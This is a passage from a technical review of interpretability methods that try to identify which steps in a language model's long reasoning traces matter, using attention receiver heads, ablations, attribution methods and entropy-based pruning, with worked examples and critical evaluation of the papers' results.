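None of these designs works on a problem that the model always solves. If every rollout reaches the same answer, the two distributions are identical and every sentence scores zero, including the ones that contain the solution. This is why Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved only some of the time, and why Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B, whose decisions varied, for the résumés. A problem that the model never solves can still be useful if its wrong answers differ. When the answer never varies, the analyst can still study the links between sentences, since the reasoning may vary anyway. With stronger models, researchers need harder problems to get varied answers, and these usually have longer traces, which take much more compute to resample.

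## Do attention patterns point to the steps that matter?

Attention weights take far less compute to obtain than rollouts, because the network already computes them when it processes a finished trace. If later sentences depend on a few earlier ones, the weights might show which ones. Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention explains what a model does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that attention patterns are good for suggesting hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires changing something inside the model.

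### From token weights to receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues average an attention head's token-to-token weights to get one score for each pair of sentences. For an earlier sentence of three tokens and a later one of two, the score is the mean of six weights. If the later sentence's first token gives the three earlier tokens weights of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, and its second token gives them 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03, the score is 0.03. Averaging keeps long sentences from scoring high just because they have more tokens. But if the head attends to only one token in a sentence, such as a number, that token's weight adds a tenth as much to the score in a sentence of thirty tokens as in one of three.

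The next step is to average down each column, which shows how much attention a sentence gets from everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues count only pairs of sentences at least four apart, since neighboring sentences attend to each other anyway. The following invented example has nine sentences, with weights in thousandths:

| Later sentence | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
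| 5 | 3 | | | | |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | | | |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 14 | | |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 | |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **12** | **2** | **2** |

This head concentrates on sentence 3. Kurtosis turns that impression into a number:

K = mean of (x − m)⁴ / [mean of (x − m)²]²,

where x runs over the column averages and m is their mean. Here m is 4, so four of the deviations are −2 and one is 8. The fourth powers average 832 and the squares average 16, which gives K = 832 / 256 = 3.25. A head with column averages of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 has the same mean but a kurtosis of only 1.7.

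Kurtosis is hard to compare directly between traces of different lengths because its maximum rises with the number of values. With five values, it can't exceed 3.25. The average trace has 144 sentences and 140 column averages, and a single outlier among those averages could raise the kurtosis to 138. Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over all the traces and call the heads with the highest averages receiver heads.

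### What the receiver heads pick out

Some heads concentrate their attention fairly consistently across problems. Bogdan and colleagues calculated each head's kurtosis separately for two halves of the problems, and the two sets of values had a correlation of .67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the receiver heads, also tended to favor the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60 between their column averages. But this correlation was .45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

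These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. This partly matches the resampling results, where plans and expressions of uncertainty also ranked high but self-checks scored low. Later text may refer back to a check often even if the check did not change the outcome.

The trace about 66666 shows similar differences. Bogdan and colleagues list sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 as examples of sentences that receive high attention. Sentence 20 starts the calculation of the decimal value, 34 introduces the formula for the number of bits, and 42 recalls the earlier answer of 20 bits. These sentences divide the trace into sensible stages. Sentence 13, where the model turns toward the right answer, is not among the examples. Receiver heads therefore seem better at outlining a trace than at finding its turning points.

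Models might learn to concentrate their attention when developers train them to reason. Bogdan and colleagues gave the same traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, which had no such training. The most attended sentences got 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. But the reasoning model had written the traces, so they were less familiar to the base model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such difference from its base version.

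*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) studies how to stop competitors from training models on published traces. The researchers ranked the sentences of 128 mathematics traces using the receiver heads of a DeepSeek reasoning model and those of Llama-3.2-3B, a small general-purpose model. The two models' rankings had a correlation of .70 before Llama was trained on DeepSeek's traces and .78 afterward. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student model inherits the teacher's important sentences. But most of the agreement was there before the training, which suggests that receiver heads respond largely to features of the text that any language model would pick up.

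### Removing the heads

A more direct test is to ablate the receiver heads (remove their contribution to the network) and see whether the model reasons worse. Bogdan and colleagues did this on 32 math problems, with 16 attempts at each. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads in each layer. Matching by layer matters because the receiver heads in this model are mostly in later layers.

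| Heads ablated (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Accuracy with all heads intact was 64.1%, and ablating 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads made no significant difference. The gap between the two kinds of ablation was clear only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads (p = .02). A group of 512 receiver heads includes many whose attention is much less concentrated than that of the top 16. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many chances to compensate for missing heads.

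*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) shows that a common way of programming ablations can give misleading results. On a copying task, it removed values that already mixed the outputs of several heads. The scores were almost unrelated to those from a correct ablation (r = .057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The paper also recommends using matched controls and data that weren't used to choose the heads. It compares its own selected heads with 1,000 random control sets. The test by Bogdan and colleagues has matched controls, but its p-value reflects variation between problems, not between sets of control heads.

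A small follow-up, *Exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, found that ablating receiver heads doubled the counterfactual importance of planning sentences. If these heads carried the influence of plans to later text, ablating them should have reduced that importance. However, the experiment used only one problem and 12 rollouts, too few to settle the question. Even a convincing ablation would show only that the model depends on the heads, which doesn't establish that the sentences they attend to matter.

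### The effect of position

A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets. The weights that a token gives to the text up to that point add up to 1, so the more text there is, the less attention each sentence gets on average. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of a trace with two prominent sentences by sentence 20 and ten by sentence 100. If the prominent sentences share the attention equally, each gets half at sentence 20 but only a tenth at sentence 100. Early sentences therefore have an advantage over late ones, because they get some of their attention while there are few other prominent sentences.

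Distance has the opposite effect, because tokens tend to attend more to recent text and a late sentence is close to everything that follows it. Leaving out pairs fewer than four sentences apart removes only part of this advantage. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. They report that they found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidates their findings, but they do not correct the scores for position.

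*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) isolated the effect of distance by inserting neutral filler between a key insight and the final answer. It used the raw attention scores, before the network converts them into weights that add up to 1, because those weights shrink automatically as the text gets longer. With filler equal to 40% of the original distance, the answer's attention to the insight fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B but by only 3.3% in Gemma-4-31B. A single correction for distance would therefore not suit every model.

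Position could also explain some of the agreement between heads and between models, because they all process the sentences in the same order. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing each sentence only with others at a similar point in the trace, such as a plan or a check with nearby calculations.

### Hiding a sentence from the rest of the trace

Bogdan and colleagues also intervene on attention directly. They feed the finished trace to the model but prevent every later token from attending to one chosen sentence, in all layers and heads. They then measure how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. The effect of sentence i on sentence j is

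effect(i → j) = average of ln KL(t) over the tokens t in sentence j,

where KL(t) is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for token t with sentence i hidden and with it visible. One forward pass gives the effects of a hidden sentence on everything after it, so an average trace takes 144 passes plus one for the unchanged trace.

Because the text stays fixed, the method leaves out any influence a sentence had by changing what the model wrote afterward. Bogdan and colleagues call the remaining effect direct, but it can still pass through the sentences in between, because hiding one sentence also changes the model's activations for them.

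In the trace about 66666, they highlight five links between distant sentences:

| Hidden sentence | Later sentence affected | Sentences apart |
|---|---|---|
| 12: plans to check the answer of 20 by converting the number or looking for leading zeros | 43: notes that the new answer is 19 bits | 31 |
| 43: notes that the new answer is 19 bits | 65: asks why the answers differ | 22 |
| 12: plans to check the answer of 20 | 66: suggests that leading zeros don't count | 54 |
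| 32: calculates 419,430 | 46: decides to check the calculations | 14 |
| 32: calculates 419,430 | 59: says the recalculated value seems correct | 27 |

Bogdan and colleagues interpret the first three links as self-correction. The model doubts its first answer, gets a different result from a second method, and uses the discrepancy to look for an explanation. The last two links form a smaller loop in which the model reaches a value, decides to check it, and confirms it.

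The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 is the most informative. Sentence 12 is the only earlier sentence that mentions leading zeros, so the model probably returned to an idea it had raised 54 sentences before. Accuracy was still falling at sentence 12, but the idea became useful once the model had two conflicting answers. An interpretability researcher could look for the attention heads that carry the idea from sentence 12 to sentence 66.

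The self-correction pattern is less certain. Bogdan and colleagues call it a tentative circuit, and it comes from one trace. The 74 sentences they analyze form 2,701 pairs, so a search for strong links that fit a sensible story would probably find some. Testing other traces where the model corrects itself would show whether the pattern recurs.

### What hiding does to the model

A model can normally attend to all of its recent text, so hiding a sentence puts it in a situation it has never encountered. For example, sentence 14 proposes to try "that approach", but if sentence 13 is hidden, the model has no access to the approach. Hiding a sentence also redistributes attention, so a token that gave the hidden sentence 20% of its attention now gives every other token 25% more. Some of the change in the model's predictions may therefore come from this disruption rather than from losing information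 it needed.

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and compare the results with those from resampling, which doesn't have it. The two methods agree only loosely. They would disagree somewhat anyway because resampling includes indirect effects, so the comparison can't show how much of the measured effect comes from the unnatural situation.

The logarithm in the formula also reduces the weight of large changes confined to a few tokens. Suppose that hiding a sentence changes one token in a later ten-token sentence with a KL divergence of 1, and the other nine with only 0.001 each. In a second ten-token sentence, every token changes by 0.01. The ordinary average is about ten times higher for the first sentence, but averaging logarithms reverses the order, with geometric means of about 0.002 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The first sentence would therefore score lower even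 if the one token that changed a lot was the decisive digit of a calculation.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that the published code for *Thought Anchors* omits a logarithm that the paper includes. It tested both versions on four models with grade-school mathematics problems, deleting the steps that each version ranked highest for a later step and measuring how much less likely the later step became. The version without the logarithm did better on all four models.

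The paper's own method, AttriCoT, scored 3–19% higher on these problems than the better version of the *Thought Anchors* method. AttriCoT measures the change in the probability of the tokens that the model wrote, while KL divergence also includes changes among tokens that it did not write. But the test favors AttriCoT, because AttriCoT scores steps by deleting them one at a time and measuring the same drop in probability that the test uses. The paper's version of the *Thought Anchors* method also deleted text instead of blocking attention to it, so the comparison is about how to measure an effect and doesn't show whether deleting a sentence is better than blocking attention to it.

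To save computation, one variant hid each step in only one layer and skipped most or all of the later layers. It scored about a third to a half as high as AttriCoT, so it lost most of the benefit of intervening.

### Stream and its pruned attention patterns

Rosser and colleagues designed Stream to find the strongest links in long traces without calculating the full attention patterns. For each block of 32 tokens, it keeps a fixed number k of the blocks those tokens can attend to.

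Suppose a block can attend to eight earlier blocks and Stream keeps k = 2 of them. Stream starts with two groups, blocks 1–4 and 5–8, and splits each in half. It scores each half by its first block, using the strongest match between any token in that block and any token in the current block. If blocks 3 and 7 score highest, Stream keeps the pairs 3–4 and 7–8 and discards the rest. It then scores the four remaining blocks individually and keeps the best two. This is fast because each round halves the group size, but it can miss strong links. Block 6 might have had the best match, but Stream never scored it because it scored that pair only by block 5.

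Rosser and colleagues applied Stream to traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it removed 97–99% of the links. If those figures are shares of the full square table, each block kept links to about three blocks. At a fixed k, the share removed rises with the length of the trace, so a higher percentage on longer traces doesn't mean the model relied on fewer links.

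Rosser and colleagues choose the smallest k at which the model still produces the same next two tokens. This is a weak test of whether the remaining links explain the trace. About 80% of the tokens in reasoning traces are nearly certain, so both tokens in a pair would be easy to predict about 64% of the time if these tokens were spread randomly. The model might predict many of those pairs from the last few words alone. Rosser and colleagues report that once the first two tokens matched, the model usually reproduced its entire output. That makes the threshold more credible, but it does not show which links the model used to write the earlier reasoning.

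Another experiment suggests that the pruning can remove links the model needs. Rosser and colleagues placed a fact in a long text and asked Gemma 3 1B to retrieve it. With heavy pruning, the model failed to retrieve facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. They explain that later blocks have more earlier text to link to but keep the same number of links, so Stream removes a larger share of their possible links. In a reasoning trace, this would affect late corrections and checks most.

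Rosser and colleagues also used such failures to trace information. In a text of 1,000 tokens, retrieval failed with k = 3 and succeeded with k = 6. They subtracted the smaller set of links from the larger one, which left the links that might have made retrieval succeed, including routes from the fact to the output. This comparison is closer to a causal test than a map of strong attention is, although they make no causal claims for Stream. The comparison also covers only attention, not the rest of each layer's computation.

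In the reasoning traces, the blocks that received the most attention contained the problem setup and the final answer. Rosser and colleagues attribute this mainly to position, because models often attend heavily to the beginning of a text and to nearby text. Plans, uncertainty and self-checks also stood out in longer traces, as in *Thought Anchors*, but calculations dominated in shorter ones.

Receiver heads became harder to identify as the traces got longer, and different heads qualified at different lengths. Bogdan and colleagues had found that the heads were fairly stable across problems, but their traces averaged about 4,200 tokens. A list of receiver heads from traces of that length may therefore not work for much longer ones, and an analyst would have to identify the heads again and use an intervention to check whether the sentences they attend to most matter.

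## How can influence be traced through thousands of tokens at an affordable cost?

Attention weights show which earlier tokens a head draws on, but not how much of that information reaches the output. Attribution methods are meant to measure this, but most of them explain one output token at a time, which causes problems in a long trace.

To explain a target of M tokens in a context of N tokens, the analyst has to run an attribution method M times over all N tokens. Doubling the length of a trace therefore quadruples the compute needed to explain all of it. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrated gradients, which adds up gradients while gradually changing a blank input into the real one, can take over 10 hours for 5,000 generated tokens.

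The other problem is that the reasoning tokens absorb most of the credit, especially those nearest the answer. In a pilot study with only one example, Pan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through filler text. As its reasoning got longer, the share of credit on reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. The recovery rate, the share of relevant prompt tokens that rank in the top 10% of prompt tokens by credit, was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so once the model reasoned first, the scores were no better than chance at finding the evidence.

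### Scoring a whole span at once

Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace to solve both problems. It scores how much of a target token's internal vector y comes from one contribution z:

proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), removing z shrinks the total from 4 to 2, so z scores 2. If z is (−1, 0), removing it raises the total to 5, and z scores zero. The score therefore gives no negative credit to contributions that push the other way.

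An attention head's contribution from token j to target token i is αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ is a vector that depends only on token j. For a whole target span S, the contributions add up to

Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ Σ αᵢⱼ,

where both sums run over the target tokens i in S. If three target tokens give token j weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, FlashTrace adds the weights and multiplies vⱼ by 0.6 once. It then calculates the proximity of the result to the sum of the three target vectors.

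This saves a lot of arithmetic because a vector has thousands of entries. With 5,000 target tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, the separate calculations take about 20.5 million operations per earlier token and layer. FlashTrace takes 5,000 additions of single numbers and about 4,096 operations on the vector, roughly 2,250 times fewer in total. The work still grows somewhat with target length because every attention weight must be added. Adding the target vectors first can hide influence if two of them point in opposite directions and cancel out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this but did not find it to be a problem in practice.

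### Passing the credit back

To recover the credit that the reasoning has absorbed, FlashTrace runs again with the reasoning tokens as its target. Each token's weight in the new target is the score it got in the previous pass. With one extra pass, the final score of a prompt token is

w = w⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀w⁽¹⁾,

where w⁽⁰⁾ and w⁽¹⁾ are its scores in the two passes and ρ₀ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning in the first. Further passes work the same way, each scaled by the share of credit that is still on the reasoning.

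Take a short version of the problem about 66666. The prompt consists of the number and a request to count its binary digits. Step 1 plans to convert the number to decimal, step 2 gets 419,430, and step 3 places this between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. Suppose the first pass gives the credit in the second column below, so ρ₀ is 0.9. Suppose also that a separate attribution of each step would give these shares:

- Step 1: 0.4 to the number and 0.6 to the request.
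- Step 2: 0.6 to the number and 0.4 to step 1.
- Step 3: 0.1 to the number, 0.1 to the request and 0.8 to step 2.

If credit is additive, the number's credit in the second pass is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.23.

| Source | First pass | Second pass, scaled by ρ₀ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The request | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Step 1: plan | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
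| Step 2: 419,430 | 0.25 | 0.48 | – |
| Step 3: powers of 2 | 0.60 | 0 | – |

The number now ranks above the request, and the prompt's share has risen from 0.10 to 0.42. The remaining 0.58 is still on steps 1 and 2, and two more passes would return all of it to the prompt. An analyst choosing steps would instead take the token scores that FlashTrace produces along the way and add them up within each step. Pan and colleagues tested only the prompt scores, so their results don't show whether the step scores identify the right steps.

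### How fast and how accurate it is

For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds. IFR, which FlashTrace builds on and which was the fastest of the other methods, took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues describe this as a speed-up of more than 130 times. The speed-up depends on the long target, since the prompt in that test had only 100 tokens. In a question-answering test with contexts of 4,096 tokens, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR 12.7. AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backward through the layers, took only 2.6 seconds but was much less accurate.

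Memory can also limit the analysis, because FlashTrace stores the attention patterns of every layer. Recomputing each layer's pattern when it is needed instead reduced peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, but took 42% longer.

The largest reported gains in accuracy are on the variable-tracking tasks, but they depend heavily on which tokens are ranked. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on FlashTrace's published examples and ranked only the tokens in the passage, leaving out the rest of the prompt. The table gives recovery rates for the two tasks where both papers used the top 10% of tokens.

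| Task | Tokens ranked | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chains, two links each | Whole prompt | 13.6% | 21.2% | 69.8% |
| Three chains, two links each | Passage only | 81.2% | 83.4% | 72.4% |
| One chain, four links | Whole prompt | 25.3% | 22.9% | 75.5% |
| One chain, four links | Passage only | 70.1% | 70.5% | 68.3% |

FlashTrace's advantage disappears in the second version. The older methods probably found the right assignments but ranked words from the question or instructions above them. If so, FlashTrace is better at keeping such words out of the top 10%, but no better at distinguishing relevant assignments from filler.

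Deletion tests measure how quickly a ranking finds influential tokens. Pan and colleagues masked the prompt tokens in order of their scores, 5% at a time, and recalculated the probability of the original reasoning and answer after each step. RISE is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. MAS adds a penalty when the scores are out of proportion to the drop in probability. On mathematics problems, FlashTrace had a RISE of 0.348, compared with 0.354 for IFR and 0.362–0.388 for the other methods. On questions that require combining several facts, its RISE was 0.128, compared with 0.146 for IFR.

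The extra passes contribute almost nothing to these results:

| Extra passes | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

Pan and colleagues write that the first extra pass significantly improves the scores, but RISE gets slightly worse and MAS improves by only 2%. The extra pass moves credit from the reasoning back to the prompt. But RISE depends only on the order of the prompt tokens, so if that order is already right, raising their share of the credit from 10% to 40% wouldn't change the score. The reasoning's absorption of credit is therefore a serious problem for measuring how much the prompt mattered, but a smaller one for ranking its parts.

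Liang and colleagues' own method, DeltaTrace, did better, with the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks, including 0.232 on mathematics. It took about as long as FlashTrace. DeltaTrace runs the model with the chosen prompt tokens intact and again with all of them masked, then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Ordinary gradients are unreliable for such a large change. Suppose one operation squares its input, and masking lowers the input from 3 to 1. The output falls from 9 to 1, a drop of 8, but the slope at 3 is 6, which predicts a drop of 12. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, which is 4 and gives the right drop. Because it does this throughout the network, the token scores add up to the measured change.

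A negative score means that a word made the response less likely. Adding up the scores over a sentence can hide this, because positive and negative scores cancel out. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) adds up absolute values instead, on the grounds that a wrong attempt with negative scores may still have led the model to the solution. A sentence with tokens at +2 and −1.5 would get 3.5 with absolute values, compared with 0.5 from a plain sum.

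### Adding up every path between sentences

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, calculate all the passes at once. Their method, CAGE, starts with a table A that shows how much of each sentence's credit goes to each earlier sentence. Any attribution method can fill the table. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales each row to add up to 1. The total influence along all paths is

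Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where A holds the direct influence, A² the influence through one sentence in between, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because influence only runs forward in the text. In the example above, it gives the number 0.67 of the credit for the answer and the request 0.33. This calculation is cheap for a table of sentences, so nearly all the cost is in filling the table.

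Scaling each row keeps the totals from growing out of control, as they did when Walker and Ewetz omitted this step. But it also hides how much a sentence depends on earlier text overall. A stock phrase that the model would write almost anywhere passes back the same share of the credit it receives as a calculation that depends on one specific number.

CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 120 deletion comparisons, across five attribution methods, four models and three datasets. It improved results by an average of 16% on short mathematics problems and 11% on the other tasks. In the mathematics problems, Walker and Ewetz also inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences and checked which sentences got the credit. CAGE raised the share of real sentences with roughly equal credit by 40% on average. This measure assumes that every real sentence matters about equally,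 and the distractors were easy to recognize. None of the tests used traces with thousands of tokens.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where adding up every path makes a large difference. A model answered a question about a picture of an officer, whose cap was important evidence. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. Many weak paths together can therefore matter more than one strong path, though this is a single picture chosen to illustrate the method.

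### Deleting each step and fitting equations

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, does not need access to the model's activations. It treats the trace as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes. For each step t, the equation is

Lₜ = γₜ + Σ βₛₜxₛ,

where Lₜ is the average log-probability of the tokens in step t, γₜ is a constant, and the sum runs over the earlier steps and the parts of the question. The variable xₛ is 1 if unit s is in the text and 0 if AttriCoT has deleted it. The coefficient βₛₜ is the influence of unit s on step t.

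By default, AttriCoT deletes each unit once and runs the model on what remains. One pass gives the new log-probabilities of all the later steps, so the number of passes equals the number of units, plus one for the full text. With only single deletions, the equations have an exact solution:

βₛₜ = Lₜ(full text) − Lₜ(text without s).

The causal model then adds nothing to ordinary leave-one-out scores, except that AttriCoT calculates them for every later step as well as the answer. It also shares their weakness of giving low scores to both steps when one duplicates the other.

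A second version also deletes randomly chosen pairs, as many as there are units. With 100 units, it tests 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so it has about a 2% chance of deleting a given pair of duplicates together. Even if it does, the equation has no term for two steps that can replace each other. The second version took twice the computation and improved the scores by about 1% or less.

The default version needs a manageable amount of compute. For an average trace in *Thought Anchors*, split into sentences, it would process about 600,000 tokens, whereas resampling has to generate 30 million. Processing existing text is also faster than generating new text because the model can handle all the tokens in parallel.

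AttriCoT also scored 9–21% higher than the masking method of Bogdan and colleagues on harder mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. On logic puzzles, the difference was at most 4%, and AttriCoT was marginally worse for one model. When language models were asked to rank the steps from the text, the best ranking reached only 43–71% of AttriCoT's score on grade-school mathematics, even though one of the rankers was much larger than the model under study.

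In these scores, influence fell steeply with distance over the first few steps and then leveled off into a long tail, so nearby steps get most of the credit here too. The question mattered most at the start of the output, less after that, and more again somewhere between the middle and about 80% of the way through. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests that the model was checking its answer against the question at that point, but does not test this.

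### What the scores leave out

FlashTrace measures information flow. Pan and colleagues state that the FlashTrace score measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target and is not a direct causal effect. AttriCoT and DeltaTrace measure sensitivity, which is how much less likely the existing text becomes when part of the context is missing. Neither kind of score shows what the model would have written if the context had been different.

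In the trace about 66666, for example, the model can still reach 19 if an analyst deletes the turning point, sentence 13, but keeps the arithmetic. The deletion may make the first words of the conversion less likely, but averaging over the step's tokens can hide this. Suppose that deleting a plan lowers the probability of the next step's first token from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves its other 29 tokens unchanged. The average drop in log-probability is ln 9 / 30, or about 0.07. Deleting a sentence that only set the notation might lower each token's log-probability by 0.1 and so score higher, even though only the plan determined what the model did next. An analyst looking for decisions should therefore also check the largest drop at any single token.

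CAGE recovers some of this indirect influence by chaining the scores. If the plan made the conversion likely and the conversion made the answer likely, the plan gets credit for both. But the calculation compares each sentence's presence with its absence, even though a model that doesn't write one plan will usually write another.

Pan and colleagues cite their deletion tests as evidence that the scores predict causal importance. Like the tests of the other methods, these mask or delete text and recalculate the probability of the original response. They show that a ranking identifies text that affects this probability, which is useful because a measure of information flow isn't guaranteed to do so. But the model never writes a new response in any of these tests, so a method could do well and still miss the sentence that determined the course of the reasoning.

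FlashTrace can also leave important tokens out of the top ranks when many tokens each contribute a little, because it spreads the credit thinly among them. The hints Macar and colleagues gave their model seem to have worked in this gradual way. Pan and colleagues advise treating the scores as a rough guide in such cases. They also suggest using FlashTrace to find the relevant passages in a long context before analyzing the model's internal features there. If a trace is too long to resample in full, an analyst could similarly use the scores to choose where to resample, and add a few evenly spaced points to catch decisions the scores miss.

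## Can cheaper signals predict which steps matter?

Deletion and resampling show which steps matter by rerunning the model on changed text, often thousands of times per trace. Predicting importance from the finished trace would take far less compute. The prediction could come from a person reading the text, the probabilities the model computed while writing it, or a probe trained on the model's activations.

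### Readers' judgments

Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to label single steps in mathematics traces as removable or not. Each sample of 1,500 steps was half core and half removable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Gemini reached at most about 60%, even when its prompt contained the problem and the whole chain of thought.

The instructions may explain part of this poor result. They define a step as removable if every later sentence is still logically supported without it, but the labels come from a search that removes many steps together. Suppose a model spends five sentences on an approach and then abandons it. The search can drop all five, but under the instructions Gemini should call the first four non-removable, because each one supports the next. Gemini also had no labeled examples to learn from.

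People had similar trouble with a related task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 university graduates the same 50 questions about traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved grade-school math problems. To prepare the questions, they deleted one step from a trace, kept everything else, and had the model regenerate a later target step. A language model then rated the similarity of the old and new versions out of 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted step had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant that it had not. In each question, participants had to identify which one of four marked earlier steps had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin without that step.

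Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor more time per question made a significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, and the body of the paper reports that this answer was right 40% of the time. The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces but below chance, at 20.9%, for Qwen3's.

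In one question, the target step was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier step had given that distance, but deleting it made no difference. The influential step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". When that was deleted, the model began to work out what to find first. A reader looking for the source of the distance would therefore pick the wrong step.

This example also shows the limits of the test. The model always wrote its most likely next token, so a tiny change in probabilities could produce a different sentence. If two openings have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a deletion that shifts each by 0.01 can reverse their order, while one that lowers the top opening's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the choice unchanged. The models also solved every problem correctly, so participants failed only at predicting which deletion would change a sentence's wording. They might do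 better at finding the calculation that an answer depends on, although Gemini's results give little reason to expect this.

### Step entropy

The model's token probabilities are available without any extra runs if the analyst saves them during generation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, use them to calculate the entropy of each step:

H(S) = Σ H(t),

where the sum runs over the tokens t in step S, and H(t) is the entropy of the model's probabilities just before it drew that token. They split traces at blank lines, replace the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy by a placeholder, and have the model answer from the result.

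They justify this rule with a proof that

I(S; A | all other steps) ≤ H(S).

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much step S reveals about the answer A once all the other steps are known. If the model was almost certain to write a step, that step adds very little information.

Longer steps have more tokens over which to add up entropy, so Li and colleagues recommend dividing the total by the number of tokens. The next table gives the total entropy and the entropy per token, in bits, for three invented steps about the number 66666.

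| Step | Tokens | Total entropy | Entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to convert to decimal | 8 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Multiplies 6 by 16⁴ | 30 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Adds the five products | 60 | 6.0 | 0.10 |

An analyst who keeps only one step would keep the addition under the total and the decision under the per-token version. The paper recommends the per-token version but refers to the total when it describes the pruning, and the results fit the total better. On MATH-500, pruning removed 80% of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's steps but only 30% of its tokens, so the remaining steps were about nine times as long on average as the pruned ones.

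The following results are for pruning 80% of the steps:

| Model | MATH-500: tokens removed | MATH-500: accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens removed | AIME 2024: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 30% | 88.2% → 88.2% | 36% | 63.3% → 56.7% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 31% | 84.4% → 82.2% | 44% | 65.5% → 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 91.4% → 91.1% | 45% | 79.3% → 81.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 33% | 92.4% → 91.8% | 55% | 79.1% → 74.1% |

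After pruning, accuracy hardly changed on MATH-500 but fell on AIME for three of the four models. Even the apparent gain for Qwen3-8B is doubtful, because its percentages correspond to 23 correct answers out of 29 before pruning and 22 out of 27 after.

Stable accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that the right steps were kept when the model barely needs the trace. On grade-school problems, QwQ-32B scored 94.1% with the full trace, 93.6% with the pruned one and 93.9% with no reasoning, so even a bad selection of steps would have looked harmless. On AIME 2024, the full trace raised its accuracy by 17 points over no reasoning, and the pruned trace kept about 12 of those points. Li and colleagues also leave in any surviving sentence that states the answer, so the model could copy the answer from the pruned trace.

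On 50 problems, they compared their rule of pruning the lowest-entropy steps first with random pruning and with pruning the highest-entropy steps first. Accuracy held under their rule until they had removed 80% of the steps. It began to fall at 40% with random pruning and immediately with high-entropy pruning. But they matched only the number of steps removed, not the amount of text, and high-entropy steps tend to be long, so pruning them deletes much more of the trace.

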